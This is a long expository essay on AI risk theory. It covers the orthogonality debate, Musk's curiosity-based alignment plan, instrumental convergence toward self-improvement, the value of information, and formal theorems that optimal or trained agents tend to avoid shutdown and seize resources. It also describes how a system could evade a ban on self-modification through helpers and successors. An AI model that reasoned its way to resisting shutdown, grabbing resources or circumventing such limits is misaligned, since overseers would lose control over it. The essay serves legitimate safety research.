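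Yudkowsky later found several flaws in this argument. He had thought of utility as a kind of substance that outcomes contain, but the possibility that all outcomes are equally valuable drops out of the calculation whether each is worth zero or 100. He had also assumed, without noticing, that whatever is right would compel any possible mind to act.

*That Tiny Note of Discord* describes how Yudkowsky's doubts began in 2000 with what seemed a minor problem: some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life was meaningless. One of them was probably Brian Atkins, who was funding Yudkowsky's institute at the time. Yudkowsky therefore tried to work out a fallback morality for an AI that got no motives from pure logic, in terms precise enough for a programmer to use. Working out the details made morality less mysterious to him, and over the following years he came to see his mistake.

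A change of mind doesn't prove the later view correct, but the 1997 argument is flawed because it assumes that nothing is at stake in a world without universal moral truths. In such a world, Atkins would still want to live, and a machine with a built-in goal would still pursue that goal.

Müller and Cannon (2021) offer a more careful objection in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They think the standard argument that AI is an existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligent machine would escape human control relies on general intelligence, which is like a person's but greater. The claim that such a machine could have any goal relies on instrumental intelligence, which is Bostrom's sense. They accept each claim in its own sense but deny that the two together support the conclusion.

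Müller and Cannon's main example is a vastly improved Go program. While it considers only moves on the board, it threatens nobody, however well it plays. It becomes a threat when it takes a wider view and realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. But a mind that can take this wider view should also be able to see that some things are more important than winning at Go. An adult playing a child can see that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and may let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why the program's thinking should widen far enough to make it dangerous and then stop. They accept that instrumental AI could cause great damage if people designed or used it badly, but they find no sound argument that superintelligence threatens human survival.

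The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and might sometimes do so. But it would need a standard for comparing that goal with another, and until it changes its goal, its present goal is the only standard it has. If a paperclip maximiser considers preserving ecosystems instead, it chooses whichever option would lead to more paperclips, so it nearly always keeps its goal. Häggström describes one exception, in which the machine changes its goal because a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip if it doesn't and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

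Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins, the thought is false, and a more intelligent program is less likely to accept it. If it means more suffering, the program can see that the thought is true but still has no reason to hold back, because it doesn't care about suffering. An intelligence maximiser might likewise become an expert in moral philosophy to help it predict what people would do.

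Häggström takes seriously one possible way to avoid this danger, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that any such agent that learns them will act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but cannot rule it out. He admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can keep a fixed final goal, which would be false if the Tall Order were true. He adds that people might not be safe even if it were true. If the moral truth were that the universe should contain as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might have a duty to turn human bodies into something that produced more pleasure per kilogram.

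The Tall Order therefore reduces the danger without removing it. If the risk would otherwise be 30%, and there is a 20% chance that the Tall Order is true and makes AI completely safe, the risk falls to 24%. Häggström estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at roughly 10%.

His reply works well against the idea that an intelligence maximiser would correct itself, because that machine has a single fixed goal by definition. It works less well for systems that training has left with a loose collection of habits and preferences. Such a system could judge one preference against the others, as people do, and might change a great deal by reflecting in this way.

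Tegmark expects such changes because people often revise their goals as they learn, and he sees no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. An AI that understood how it worked might find the goal its designers gave it as banal as people find their genes' "goal" of reproduction, and look for loopholes. It might also discover that "intelligence", like "soul", doesn't refer to anything definite, and have to replace it, but none of this gives the AI a reason to become kind.

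Häggström, crediting Armstrong, pictures the goal of a self-revising AI as a point moving through a space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could settle almost anywhere. Under the Tall Order, it could settle only at the one true morality. There might also be only a few places where it could settle, or none, and the philosopher Nick Land has argued that it would end up at intelligence itself. Designers who could not fix a machine's goal would have to find a starting goal that would drift towards a good one. Goal drift makes it less certain that an intelligence maximiser would remain one, but its new goal could be just as dangerous.

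### Whether it would keep people because they are interesting

Elon Musk has recommended a goal close to maximising intelligence as a way to make AI safe. In July 2023, he said that the safest AI for his new company, xAI, to build would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Shin, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, 2023). He thought a superintelligence would find a world with humanity much more interesting than one without it. He preferred this to programming morality into AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use. He also feared that a machine with a moral code might come to pursue the opposite.

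Musk developed the idea in a February 2026 interview with John Collison and Dwarkesh Patel on the podcast Cheeky Pint. He predicted that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in perhaps five or six years, and he did not expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. But he thought they could give it values that "cause intelligence to be propagated into the universe". In his view, this follows from xAI's mission to understand the universe, because understanding requires intelligence.

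Musk's case for his proposal begins with how little a machine would gain by getting rid of people. He points out that the Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's energy, so taking that share would give a machine that could build freely in space a negligible number of extra robots or solar cells. The machine would lose the only known civilisation, and with it any chance to see how humanity would develop. Musk adds that an agent trying to understand the universe needs "scope" as well as scale, meaning many types of intelligence, so more copies of the same robot would be a poor substitute for people. He presents this as a matter of probability, and says only that trying to give AI such values is better than not trying.

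Musk's argument is a serious challenge to the danger argument, because it describes an agent that has a use for endless resources and still leaves people alone. But it compares humanity only with rocks and identical robots, while a maximiser would compare it with everything else it could make from the same resources. Patel objected that people are less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into, and that it could build a million varieties of robot. Mowshowitz makes the same point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. He also notes that, for an agent that wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to establish is "nowhere". As in the dark room example, the agent would improve its predictions by making the world simpler.

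Patel also observed that people are trying to understand the universe without helping chimpanzees to expand. Musk replied that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have created protected zones for them. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said that Grok, xAI's model, would care about expanding human civilisation, and that he would make a point of telling it to. But that instruction adds a second goal, which would be unnecessary if curiosity guaranteed that an AI would care about human expansion.

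The blogger Scott Alexander had raised a more basic objection in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, but their curiosity is rarely good for the flies. An AI that found people fascinating might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand, learn the general principles and then run simulations that needed few resources. Its interest could also fade. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then returned to harsher experiments once they found out.

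A machine that maximised intelligence could lose its reason to preserve people once it had studied them. Suppose it could use the site of a city for 100 units of computing power. It estimates a 5% chance that studying the inhabitants for a year would reveal something worth 1,000 units elsewhere, and the delay would lose it 20 units. The study's expected value is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 units, which is more than the loss, so the machine waits. If, after that year, further observation would tell it nothing useful, the people have no more value to it as a source of information, and the site is still worth 100 units.

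The machine in this example investigates people without being curious about them in the human sense. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in reply to the hope that any superintelligence would come to love discovery because it has to learn about the world. Human curiosity is an emotion, and people regard the pursuit of knowledge as good in itself. Curiosity is useful because it helps people decide which information is worth the effort of getting, and an agent can decide that by calculation.

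Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a calculating machine need not miss discoveries whose value nobody could foresee, such as buried treasure that a curious person might find by poking at an odd patch of soil. The machine could learn from past cases that investigating oddities sometimes leads to something valuable. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawks from the bathroom, and of digging up discoloured ground when digging takes little effort.

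Such a machine would also have no reason to acquire the emotion of curiosity. In their example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes could correctly foresee that a version of itself that valued happiness would be happy and would never want to change back. But that version would spend resources on happiness that could have gone into cubes, so the AI would refuse to change. They think the same applies to curiosity, and compare acquiring it to a chess player growing sentimentally attached to pawns. They think a superintelligence would most likely explore by pure calculation, but they aren't certain, since training might leave an AI with strange instincts of its own.

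This argument doesn't rule out Musk's plan, because he wants developers to build curiosity in deliberately. But it does mean developers couldn't count on curiosity appearing if the plan failed. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI that valued fascination could probably satisfy that value better with something other than people.

It would also be difficult to build curiosity into an AI, because rewarding its behaviour doesn't determine which goal it acquires. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity, uncovering Mayan cities and sending probes to the moons of Neptune. But it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and so prefer the solar system empty. It might care only about things that already exist, and ban people from having children because children make the world more complicated.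 Or it might value complexity in a mathematical sense, in which random noise is more complex than people.

Yudkowsky and Soares think this difficulty has already appeared in practice. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they recall that Grok was instructed not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it went on to call itself "MechaHitler" and make antisemitic accusations. The incident shows that a simple instruction about truth can have effects its writers never intended. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence trained to be curious would want, because it involved a chatbot's instructions rather than a settled goal.

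Alexander is also unconvinced by Musk's fear that a moral code might flip into its opposite. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT firmly against Nazism, and he had never seen that training reverse. If such reversals were common, a curious AI could also flip and prefer moon rocks to people.

He would rather have developers work first on AI that follows orders. Musk could then order that AI to be as curious as possible, and tell it to stop if it began vivisecting people. A system built to be curious above all else would have no reason to obey. Musk would probably answer that nobody will be able to give orders to something a million times more intelligent than humanity. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, argues in a reply quoted by Mowshowitz that people don't have to accept that situation, because they can still call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

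## Why greater intelligence helps with almost any goal

Most engineers would rather have a machine that plays chess, runs a warehouse or computes pi than one that maximises intelligence. But even a chess machine may have reason to become more intelligent, because better planning helps with almost any goal.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, gave the argument in its plainest form:

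1. An AI system has goals and takes the actions that best serve them.
2. Once it is capable enough, those actions include changing its own software or hardware.
3. An improvement to itself makes every later action more effective.
4. Improving itself is therefore extremely valuable to it, whatever its goals are.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Suppose Omohundro's chess robot wins half its games. A clever opening trap might win it one extra game. A better search algorithm that raises its win rate from 50% to 55% would win it about 500 extra games over its next 10,000. The same reasoning applies to a robot that plays draughts or sorts parcels, so the argument hardly depends on the goal, though it does depend on how much the robot still has to do. With one game left to play, the same algorithm would gain the robot only a twentieth of a win on average.

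*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by the research group Responsible Intelligent Systems, disputes the second step on the grounds that a chess program cannot pursue its goal outside the search space its programmers defined. That space consists of board positions and does not include the program's own source code. This is a good objection to treating ordinary chess programs as dangerous, but Omohundro restricts his claim to systems powerful enough to model themselves and the world around them. The objection is also weaker against an agent that writes software, because such an agent can already change program code.

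### Bostrom's argument and a later restatement

Bostrom's version concerns thinking in particular, which he calls cognitive enhancement, and he words it more cautiously:

1. Improvements in rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions.
2. Better decisions make the agent more likely to achieve its final goals.
3. Both of these hold for a wide range of goals and situations.
4. Many kinds of intelligent agent therefore have an instrumental reason to improve their own thinking.

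Bostrom says "tend" and "many" because he doesn't think every improvement is worth having. He and Omohundro differ most clearly over whether an agent should cure itself of irrationality. In Omohundro's example, someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. Omohundro expects a self-improving AI to search itself for all such weaknesses, including those nobody has exploited yet, and to remove them if doing so doesn't take too many resources. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he concludes that self-improving systems will converge on the rational agent of economic theory.

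Bostrom replies that a weakness does no harm until someone exploits it. Suppose an agent believes there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it won't. It would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and another 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. If a bookmaker sold it both tickets, it would lose 20p whatever the weather. But if the agent meets such a bookmaker once a year, and correcting its beliefs would cost £5, the repair would take 25 years to pay for itself. An agent that never bets would have even less reason to correct them. Omohundro also makes an exception for repairs that take a lot of resources, so the two disagree about how many weaknesses are worth fixing.

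Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the 2025 supplement to their book. They compare AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all need to stop for fuel. They imagine a superintelligence with perhaps ten million strange preferences instead of a single goal. Better reasoning would help it satisfy all of them, whereas a new alloy would help only with those that required metal. They think an AI might also come to value being larger or smarter for its own sake, but their argument doesn't depend on this. The superintelligence they imagine would prefer quick, reliable plans to slow, risky ones, which could give it a reason to avoid a long or dangerous redesign.

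Another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, says that whatever you want, you can probably get more of it by becoming smarter. Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs could not yet remake themselves as they pleased, because they understood the enormous collection of numbers that makes up a trained model no better than people understand their own neurons. An AI would have to either learn to read and edit those numbers or design a new kind of AI that was easier to understand.

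### What knowledge is worth

All these arguments rely on the link between better thinking and better results. Decision theory can make the part of that link that concerns knowledge exact. The best-known proof comes from Good, who had coined the term "intelligence explosion" two years earlier. *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (Pettigrew, 2024) traces the result further back, to a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson and to notes that Frank Ramsey never published.

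The value of a piece of information is the expected value of choosing after learning it, minus the expected value of choosing now. In a notation close to that of Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, this is

Value of information = Σ p(E) × max EU(f given E) − max EU(f)

where E is something the agent might learn, p(E) is the probability of learning it, and EU(f) is the expected utility of an option f. The sum runs over everything the agent might learn, and "max" means that it picks the best option each time.

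Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option worth 5 and a risky one worth 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise worth nothing. The risky option has an expected value of 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an agent that has to choose now takes the safe one. If it could first find out whether the risky option will succeed, it would take that option only when it will, and the agent could expect 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. The knowledge is therefore worth 7 − 5 = 2. The agent should get it if doing so uses up 1, since the remaining 6 is more than the safe 5, but not if doing so uses up 3, since that leaves only 4.

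Good proved that this value is never negative as long as the information is free, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The value is positive only if the agent might learn something that would change its choice. If the risky option could yield at most 4, knowing its outcome in advance would have no value, because the safe 5 would be better either way.

The theorem is about what an agent can expect on average, so true information can still do harm in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, you think sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you plan to stay in. You then learn that it isn't raining, which raises the average for going out to 10, so you go out. If it turns out to be windy, you get 6 and would have done better not knowing. Finding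 out whether it is raining was still a good policy, because two times in three you can expect 10 and the other time you stay in and get 8. That averages about 9.3, compared with 8 if you stay in without finding out.

The proof also depends on several assumptions that may not hold for real agents. Gathering and thinking about the information must be free, and no deadline can pass while the agent does so. The agent must also place no final value on ignorance. If it disliked knowing the outcome as much as losing 3, this would have the same effect as a price of 3, and it should refuse to look. Bostrom adds that other agents must not be able to see what it knows, since they might treat it differently if they could.

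Neth points out that the argument also assumes the agent is certain it will draw the right conclusions from what it learns. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will misread the news about the risky option and confidently act on the opposite. When it misreads, it takes the safe 5 if the risky option would have paid and gets nothing if it wouldn't, for an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2. Looking is then worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.5, less than the 5 it can get without looking. It should therefore refuse the news even though it is free, while an agent with better judgement could accept it.

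### From knowledge to intelligence

Information is what an agent knows, while intelligence affects what it can do with that knowledge. Two doctors may look at the same scan and only one may see the tumour. In the example, suppose nobody can tell the agent whether the risky option will succeed, but it can study some evidence and judge for itself. If its judgements are right 80% of the time, following them gives an expected value of 6, which is 1 more than always choosing the safe option gives. If they are right only 60% of the time, following them gives 5, the same as the safe option.

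Improving accuracy from 50% to 60% would therefore be worth nothing here, and improving it from 60% to 80% would be worth 1. The agent would also keep the better judgement for later decisions. If it expects to face a thousand such choices, the second improvement is worth 1,000, whereas a tip about one outcome is never worth more than 2. This calculation illustrates Omohundro's third step.

Pettigrew shows that the same framework can cover reasoning, using an idea from the philosopher Ian Hacking. A student called Jonas wants to know whether a formula in logic is true in all four possible cases. Before he starts, he gives equal probability to each of the sixteen possible patterns of true and false. Only one of them makes the formula true in every case, so he gives that a probability of 1/16. Each case he works out rules out half the remaining patterns, and his probability rises to 1/8, 1/4,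 1/2 and finally 1. He has ruled out possibilities just as evidence would, without gathering any from the world. The framework can therefore put a value on an hour of thought as well as an hour of research.

Putting a value on becoming more intelligent is harder. The formula compares options that the agent has already listed, but much of the benefit of intelligence comes from finding options that nobody had listed. It also assumes that the agent's goals stay the same, whereas a redesign might produce a successor with other goals. Good's theorem therefore supports the claim that intelligence is useful, but it doesn't prove that an agent should always want more of it.

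### Improving or producing

An agent that spends time improving itself has less time to work on its goal. Suppose the pi machine has ten months left. Each month it can either compute digits or improve its program, and it starts at a rate of one trillion digits a month. An improvement raises only the output that comes after it, so the machine should do all its improving first. If every month of improvement doubles the rate, eight months raise it to 256 trillion digits a month, and the machine can compute 512 trillion digits in the remaining two. The table compares this with improvements that each raise the rate by only 10%.

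| Months spent improving | Trillions of digits if each improvement doubles the rate | Trillions of digits if each improvement adds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 160 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 512 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 512 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

If each month of improvement doubles the machine's computing rate, it should spend eight or nine of its ten months on improvement. It should spend all ten months computing if each month of improvement would add only 10%. One month of improvement leaves nine months for computing, so the rate must rise by more than one ninth, or about 11%, to make up for the lost month. This threshold rises as time runs out. With two months left, a month of improvement would have to double the rate just to break even.

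A longer future makes small gains worthwhile. If the machine had a hundred months, the threshold at the start would be one in 99, or about 1%, so improvements of 10% would be well worth making. The machine should improve for 89 months and compute for eleven, producing more than 50,000 trillion digits instead of 100 trillion. This assumes that 10% improvements never run out. If the gains shrink, the machine should stop improving much sooner. Suppose it has ten months and successive improvements add 100%, 50%, 25% and 12.5%. It should make the first three, which raise its rate to 3.75 trillion digits a month and let it produce about 26 trillion in the remaining seven months. A fourth would reduce the total to about 25 trillion.

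Omohundro's own theory contains a stopping rule of this kind. In the Stanford talk, he describes a system that has to divide its resources between running its program and thinking about how to run it better. It could also think about how much to think, and so on without end, but he says that at some point acting has a higher expected utility than thinking more. His claim that self-improvement is extremely valuable therefore depends on how large the gains are and how much time is left to use them.

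An intelligence maximiser, by contrast, would spend all ten months on improvement and produce no digits. If each month's improvement doubles its ability, it ends up 1,024 times as capable, and for the first eight months it behaves just like a sensible pi machine. If each improvement adds only 10%, the two behave differently from the start. An agent that keeps making improvements it will never have time to use is either making a mistake or values improvement for its own sake.

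### When more intelligence is not worth having

Bostrom lists several reasons why an agent might prefer to know less or be less intelligent. The simplest is that knowledge and intelligence require storage, processing, time and effort. Another is that the agent may have access to reliable advice. In the choice between the safe 5 and the risky 10, an agent with a free and trustworthy adviser already expects 7, so learning to predict the outcome for itself would add nothing. In a 2014 commentary for IEET, a technology ethics institute, John Danaher points out that people routinely let others do their thinking, and that this is one reason for building AI. But the agent still needs enough intelligence to tell a good adviser from a bad one, and it takes a risk if the adviser's interests might change.

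Ignorance can also be an advantage when others know about it. Robbers have no reason to threaten a night guard if they know he doesn't have the combination to the safe. Learning it would put him in more danger, even if the information was true and took no effort to get. Intelligence can have the same drawback. A negotiator might lose a job to a less cunning rival because the company can check what the rival is doing. Bostrom also allows for agents whose final goals include not knowing certain things.

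Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, which swims about as a larva looking for a suitable rock, then attaches itself permanently. According to Bostrom, it then has less need for complex information processing, and it digests part of its own brain. Maintaining the whole brain would take a lot of energy for the few decisions that remain. Danaher compares convergent goals to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls a "good trick", such as eyesight, which evolution has produced many times because it helps in nearly every environment. The sea squirt shows that a good trick can stop being worth the energy it uses when an animal's situation changes.

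These points limit which improvements an agent has reason to seek, but they don't refute the claim that intelligence is useful for a wide range of goals. The pi machine would gain from better arithmetic and perhaps from chip design, but not from learning to recognise faces unless it had to deal with people to get its chips. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* similarly argues that an AI would optimise its ability to reach its goals, not pure general intelligence. An AI that became more capable for instrumental reasons could therefore remain poor at anything that didn't serve its goal.

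Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement could be enormously valuable to an agent that has fairly unbounded goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Becoming first could give it a decisive advantage over everyone else, which it could use to shape the future on a vast scale. Suppose an agent can either produce 100 units by working steadily or spend all its time on an attempt at enhancement that has a 1% chance of giving it control of a million units. The attempt has an expected value of 10,000 units, so an agent that always wants more should make it, but an agent that needs only 100 units should keep working, since that already gives it everything it wants. Few agents are ever in a position to become the first superintelligence, and the incentive for enhancement there is far stronger than any that ordinary agents face. Evidence that most systems gain little from improving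 themselves would therefore be a poor guide to a system in that position.

### Gaining capability through tools and helpers

An agent can become more capable without changing itself, as the pi machine does when it takes the warehouse of calculators. Bostrom treats better technology as a convergent instrumental goal alongside cognitive enhancement, and attaches similar conditions to both. The agent has to consider the resources needed to obtain a new tool, learn to use it, and integrate it with its other tools.

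Suppose the pi machine computes 1 trillion digits a month, has ten months left, and is choosing between two ways to speed up. Retraining itself would raise its rate by 50% but take four months, so it would compute 6 × 1.5 = 9 trillion digits, less than the 10 trillion it could compute without any improvement. Connecting itself to a rented processor would raise its rate by only 40% but take one month, giving 9 × 1.4 = 12.6 trillion. The machine should rent the processor even though retraining would make it faster in the end. Using a tool also makes the machine less likely to damage its own goals by accident, because it doesn't alter itself. Omohundro stresses that self-modification is a sensitive action for this reason, and he expects systems to study themselves carefully before attempting it.

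Omohundro also argues that a ban on self-modification would not hold, because a system could use tools and helpers to get around it. If engineers locked its code, it could build a separate system with the improved design, hire others to act for it, or run better code in a layer on top of the unchanged old code. Giving it a revulsion against changing itself would not help, because these methods would not trigger the revulsion. The argument assumes that the engineers control only the system's own code. Each method would be harder if they also controlled its spending, its network access and what it could run.

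Given his examples, the argument supports gaining capability in general more strongly than it supports self-modification. This distinction should not much reassure people who want to limit a machine's power, because a machine that never changes its own code but acquires a million processors and a staff of expert helpers could be just as hard to stop as one that has redesigned itself.

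## Whether AI agents will pursue what is useful to them

Even if greater capability would help with almost any goal, AI agents might not seek it. Several researchers have tried to settle the question mathematically. Most of their theorems are about power rather than intelligence, so they bear on self-improvement only indirectly.

### From usefulness to catastrophe

Thorstad uses the example of robbing a bank to distinguish what is useful to an agent from what the agent will pursue. He calls the claim that certain things would be useful to many agents "Goal Realization", and the claim that many agents would pursue them "Goal Pursuit". A stronger claim, which he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", is that many agents would pursue these things so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

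Suppose an AI system schedules operations for a hospital and could become a better planner by retraining itself. If better planning would shorten the waiting lists, Goal Realization holds for this system. Goal Pursuit requires more, because retraining might also take the system offline for a week or break a rule it cares about. If it gains 10 points from shorter lists but loses 3 from the week offline and 20 from breaking the rule, it won't retrain itself. Even if it did, it might do so overnight on the hospital's own computers and harm nobody. A catastrophe would require the system to want so much more ability that it seized computers people depended on, stopped anyone from interfering, and judged the gain worth the harm.

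Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a prediction therefore depends on how much weight the agent gives to each of its goals. For the hospital system, it depends on the 20 points. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals, but it would not be dangerous. Thorstad describes two ways an agent's weights could be bad enough for a catastrophe. The agent might care far too little about people losing control. Or it might care a reasonable amount but value something else so highly that a feasible quantity of it would outweigh any harm, as with the machine whose score has no limit for intelligence but a cap for human welfare.

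*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Goal Realization needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and finds fault with accounts based on probability and on fit. The pi machine illustrates the difficulty. Its risky redesign raised the expected number of digits from 100 trillion to 180 trillion, but lowered the chance of computing at least 100 trillion from 100% to 60%. Whether the redesign promotes the machine's goal depends on which of these figures matters. Most of the theorems avoid the problem by assuming that agents judge options by their average outcome.

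### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the best-known result. A toy case contains the main idea. An agent can either shut down, in which case it stays off, or continue and then settle in one of two rooms. There are three final outcomes, and the agent could rank them in six orders:

| Best | Middle | Worst | What the agent does |
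|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Left room | Right room | Shuts down |
| Off | Right room | Left room | Shuts down |
| Left room | Off | Right room | Continues |
| Left room | Right room | Off | Continues |
| Right room | Off | Left room | Continues |
| Right room | Left room | Off | Continues |

In four of the six possible preference orders, the agent's best outcome is one of the two rooms, which it can reach only by continuing. With nine rooms, this would be true of nine-tenths of the orders. The agents that continue do so to reach the outcome they like best. They need not dislike being off, and two of the four rank it second.

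Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves among states and collects a reward in each. They take any assignment of rewards to states and shuffle the rewards among the states. They say "most" goals favour a choice if at least as many of the shuffled versions favour it as oppose it. When one choice leads to a larger set of lasting outcomes than another, in a precise sense of "larger", most goals favour that choice.

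Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over a range of goals. Suppose each outcome's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. An agent that can only stay switched off expects 1/2 per step, while one that can pick the better of two rooms expects 2/3. With nine rooms to choose from, it expects 9/10. They apply the theorem to the video game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other outcomes. They conclude that most goals would favour avoiding the ghost, including goals unrelated to the game's score.

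The theorem assumes an optimal agent, one that always finds the best course of action. It also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can see which one it is in. The result about shutdown further requires the agent to care about its average reward over an endless future. In the toy case, an agent that cared only about its next step would have no special reason to continue, because the two rooms lie further ahead.

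The most doubtful assumption is that every shuffled goal counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers may be more likely to specify some of these goals than others. If engineers reliably train an agent to rank "off" first whenever they ask it to stop, the four orders that favour continuing don't help predict what that agent will do.

### Self-improvement as a way of opening options

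The theorem applies to self-improvement only if we treat improving oneself as a choice that makes more outcomes possible. Suppose an agent can either start work now and bring about outcome A or B, or improve itself first and bring about C, D, E or F. If each of the six outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, it improves itself first in four cases out of six.

A small change to the example reverses this. Suppose that self-improvement adds options C and D to A and B, but takes time that the agent would rather not lose. Half of all rankings of the four options put A or B first. Agents with those rankings start work at once, because they can already get what they most want. The rest improve themselves only if they prefer C or D to both A and B by enough to justify the delay. So at most half of the agents improve themselves, even though doing so only adds options.

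Risk can also cancel the advantage. Suppose the values the agent assigns to outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Without improving, it can choose the best of two outcomes, worth 2/3 on average. After improving, it can choose the best of four, worth 4/5. But if the redesign has a one-in-six chance of destroying the agent, an outcome worth nothing to it, the average for improving falls to 5/6 × 4/5 = 2/3, the same as for not improving. Improvement may close off options too. For example, the operators might shut down any system they caught editing its own code, or the successor might use its new abilities for some other goal.

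A deeper difficulty is that the agent in the theorem is already optimal. It knows the best plan from every state, so better reasoning would not help it. The model can represent an improvement that unlocks new actions, such as a faster processor, but not an agent becoming able to notice a good plan it had overlooked, which is a large part of what people mean by becoming more intelligent.

### A model of agents that gather resources

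In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources directly. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent allocates its resources among them. The resources it allocates to a region determine what it can do there, and some actions produce new resources. The agent chooses the sequence of actions that leads to the final state it values most. Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether it would leave alone a region whose condition doesn't matter to it, such as the one where people live.

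Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it gives back at least as many resources as it uses, even if it needs some to start. Building solar panels is their example. They prove that if a region offers a cheap lunch, and the proceeds would let the agent do better elsewhere than it ever could without them, then every optimal plan includes taking resources from that region. This holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the region, provided the gain elsewhere is large enough.

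One illustration is the "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits and the agent wants as many 1s as possible. Burning a bit makes it permanently useless but releases one unit of energy, which is enough to flip another bit from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent's region contains four 0s and the people's region contains four bits of either value. If the agent uses only its own region, it can burn two bits and flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can flip all four of its own, for a score of 4. Even an agent that also wanted 1s in the people's region would turn the bits there into 1s or burn them, whatever arrangement the people preferred.

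The agent in this model, like Bostrom's machine that computes pi, cooperates with people only while that best serves its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think trade may therefore be the better option for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity.

The model comes closer to covering self-improvement than the theorem about options does, because its resources can include technology and computing power. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest modelling computing power with an agent that can normally act only once every hundred turns, but acts more often once it has certain resources. Over a thousand turns, such an agent would have ten actions. If it spent the first three acquiring computers that let it act every turn, it would have 700 more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares regard this approach as rather makeshift, because their agent stands outside the universe it acts on and already finds the best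 plan. They suggest that becoming more rational might be a convergent goal only for agents whose reasoning is limited. Their model leaves out these agents, which also have the most to gain from self-improvement.

### Goals that training leaves open

Real AI systems are not optimal, and their goals come from training. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extend the theorem to many non-optimal agents. They find that the key property is being "retargetable", which roughly means that changing an agent's goal can redirect its choices. A range of decision procedures have this property, including some that learn by interacting with an environment.

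In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) apply the idea to training. They start from the fact that many goals can fit the same training record. In the video game CoinRun, for example, developers reward an agent for reaching a coin that is always at the end of the level. The agent might learn to seek the coin or the end of the level, and nobody can tell which until the coin is somewhere else. In tests with the coin moved, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar call the set of goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training its training-compatible goal set, and they assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random.

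They then put the agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or go on to other new states. The rewards for these states could not have affected its training, so swapping them gives another goal that fits everything the agent did. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent could keep returning to gives a goal that favours continuing. If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour continuing, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is 90%.

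The swap works partly because the agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it collect that reward at every step. If being off is worth 10 and a room is worth 3 per visit, four visits to the room are worth more than being off, provided the agent doesn't discount later rewards too heavily. Krakovna and Kramar also assume that rewards are never negative. Without this assumption, an agent that expected to lose a point at every step might choose to shut down.

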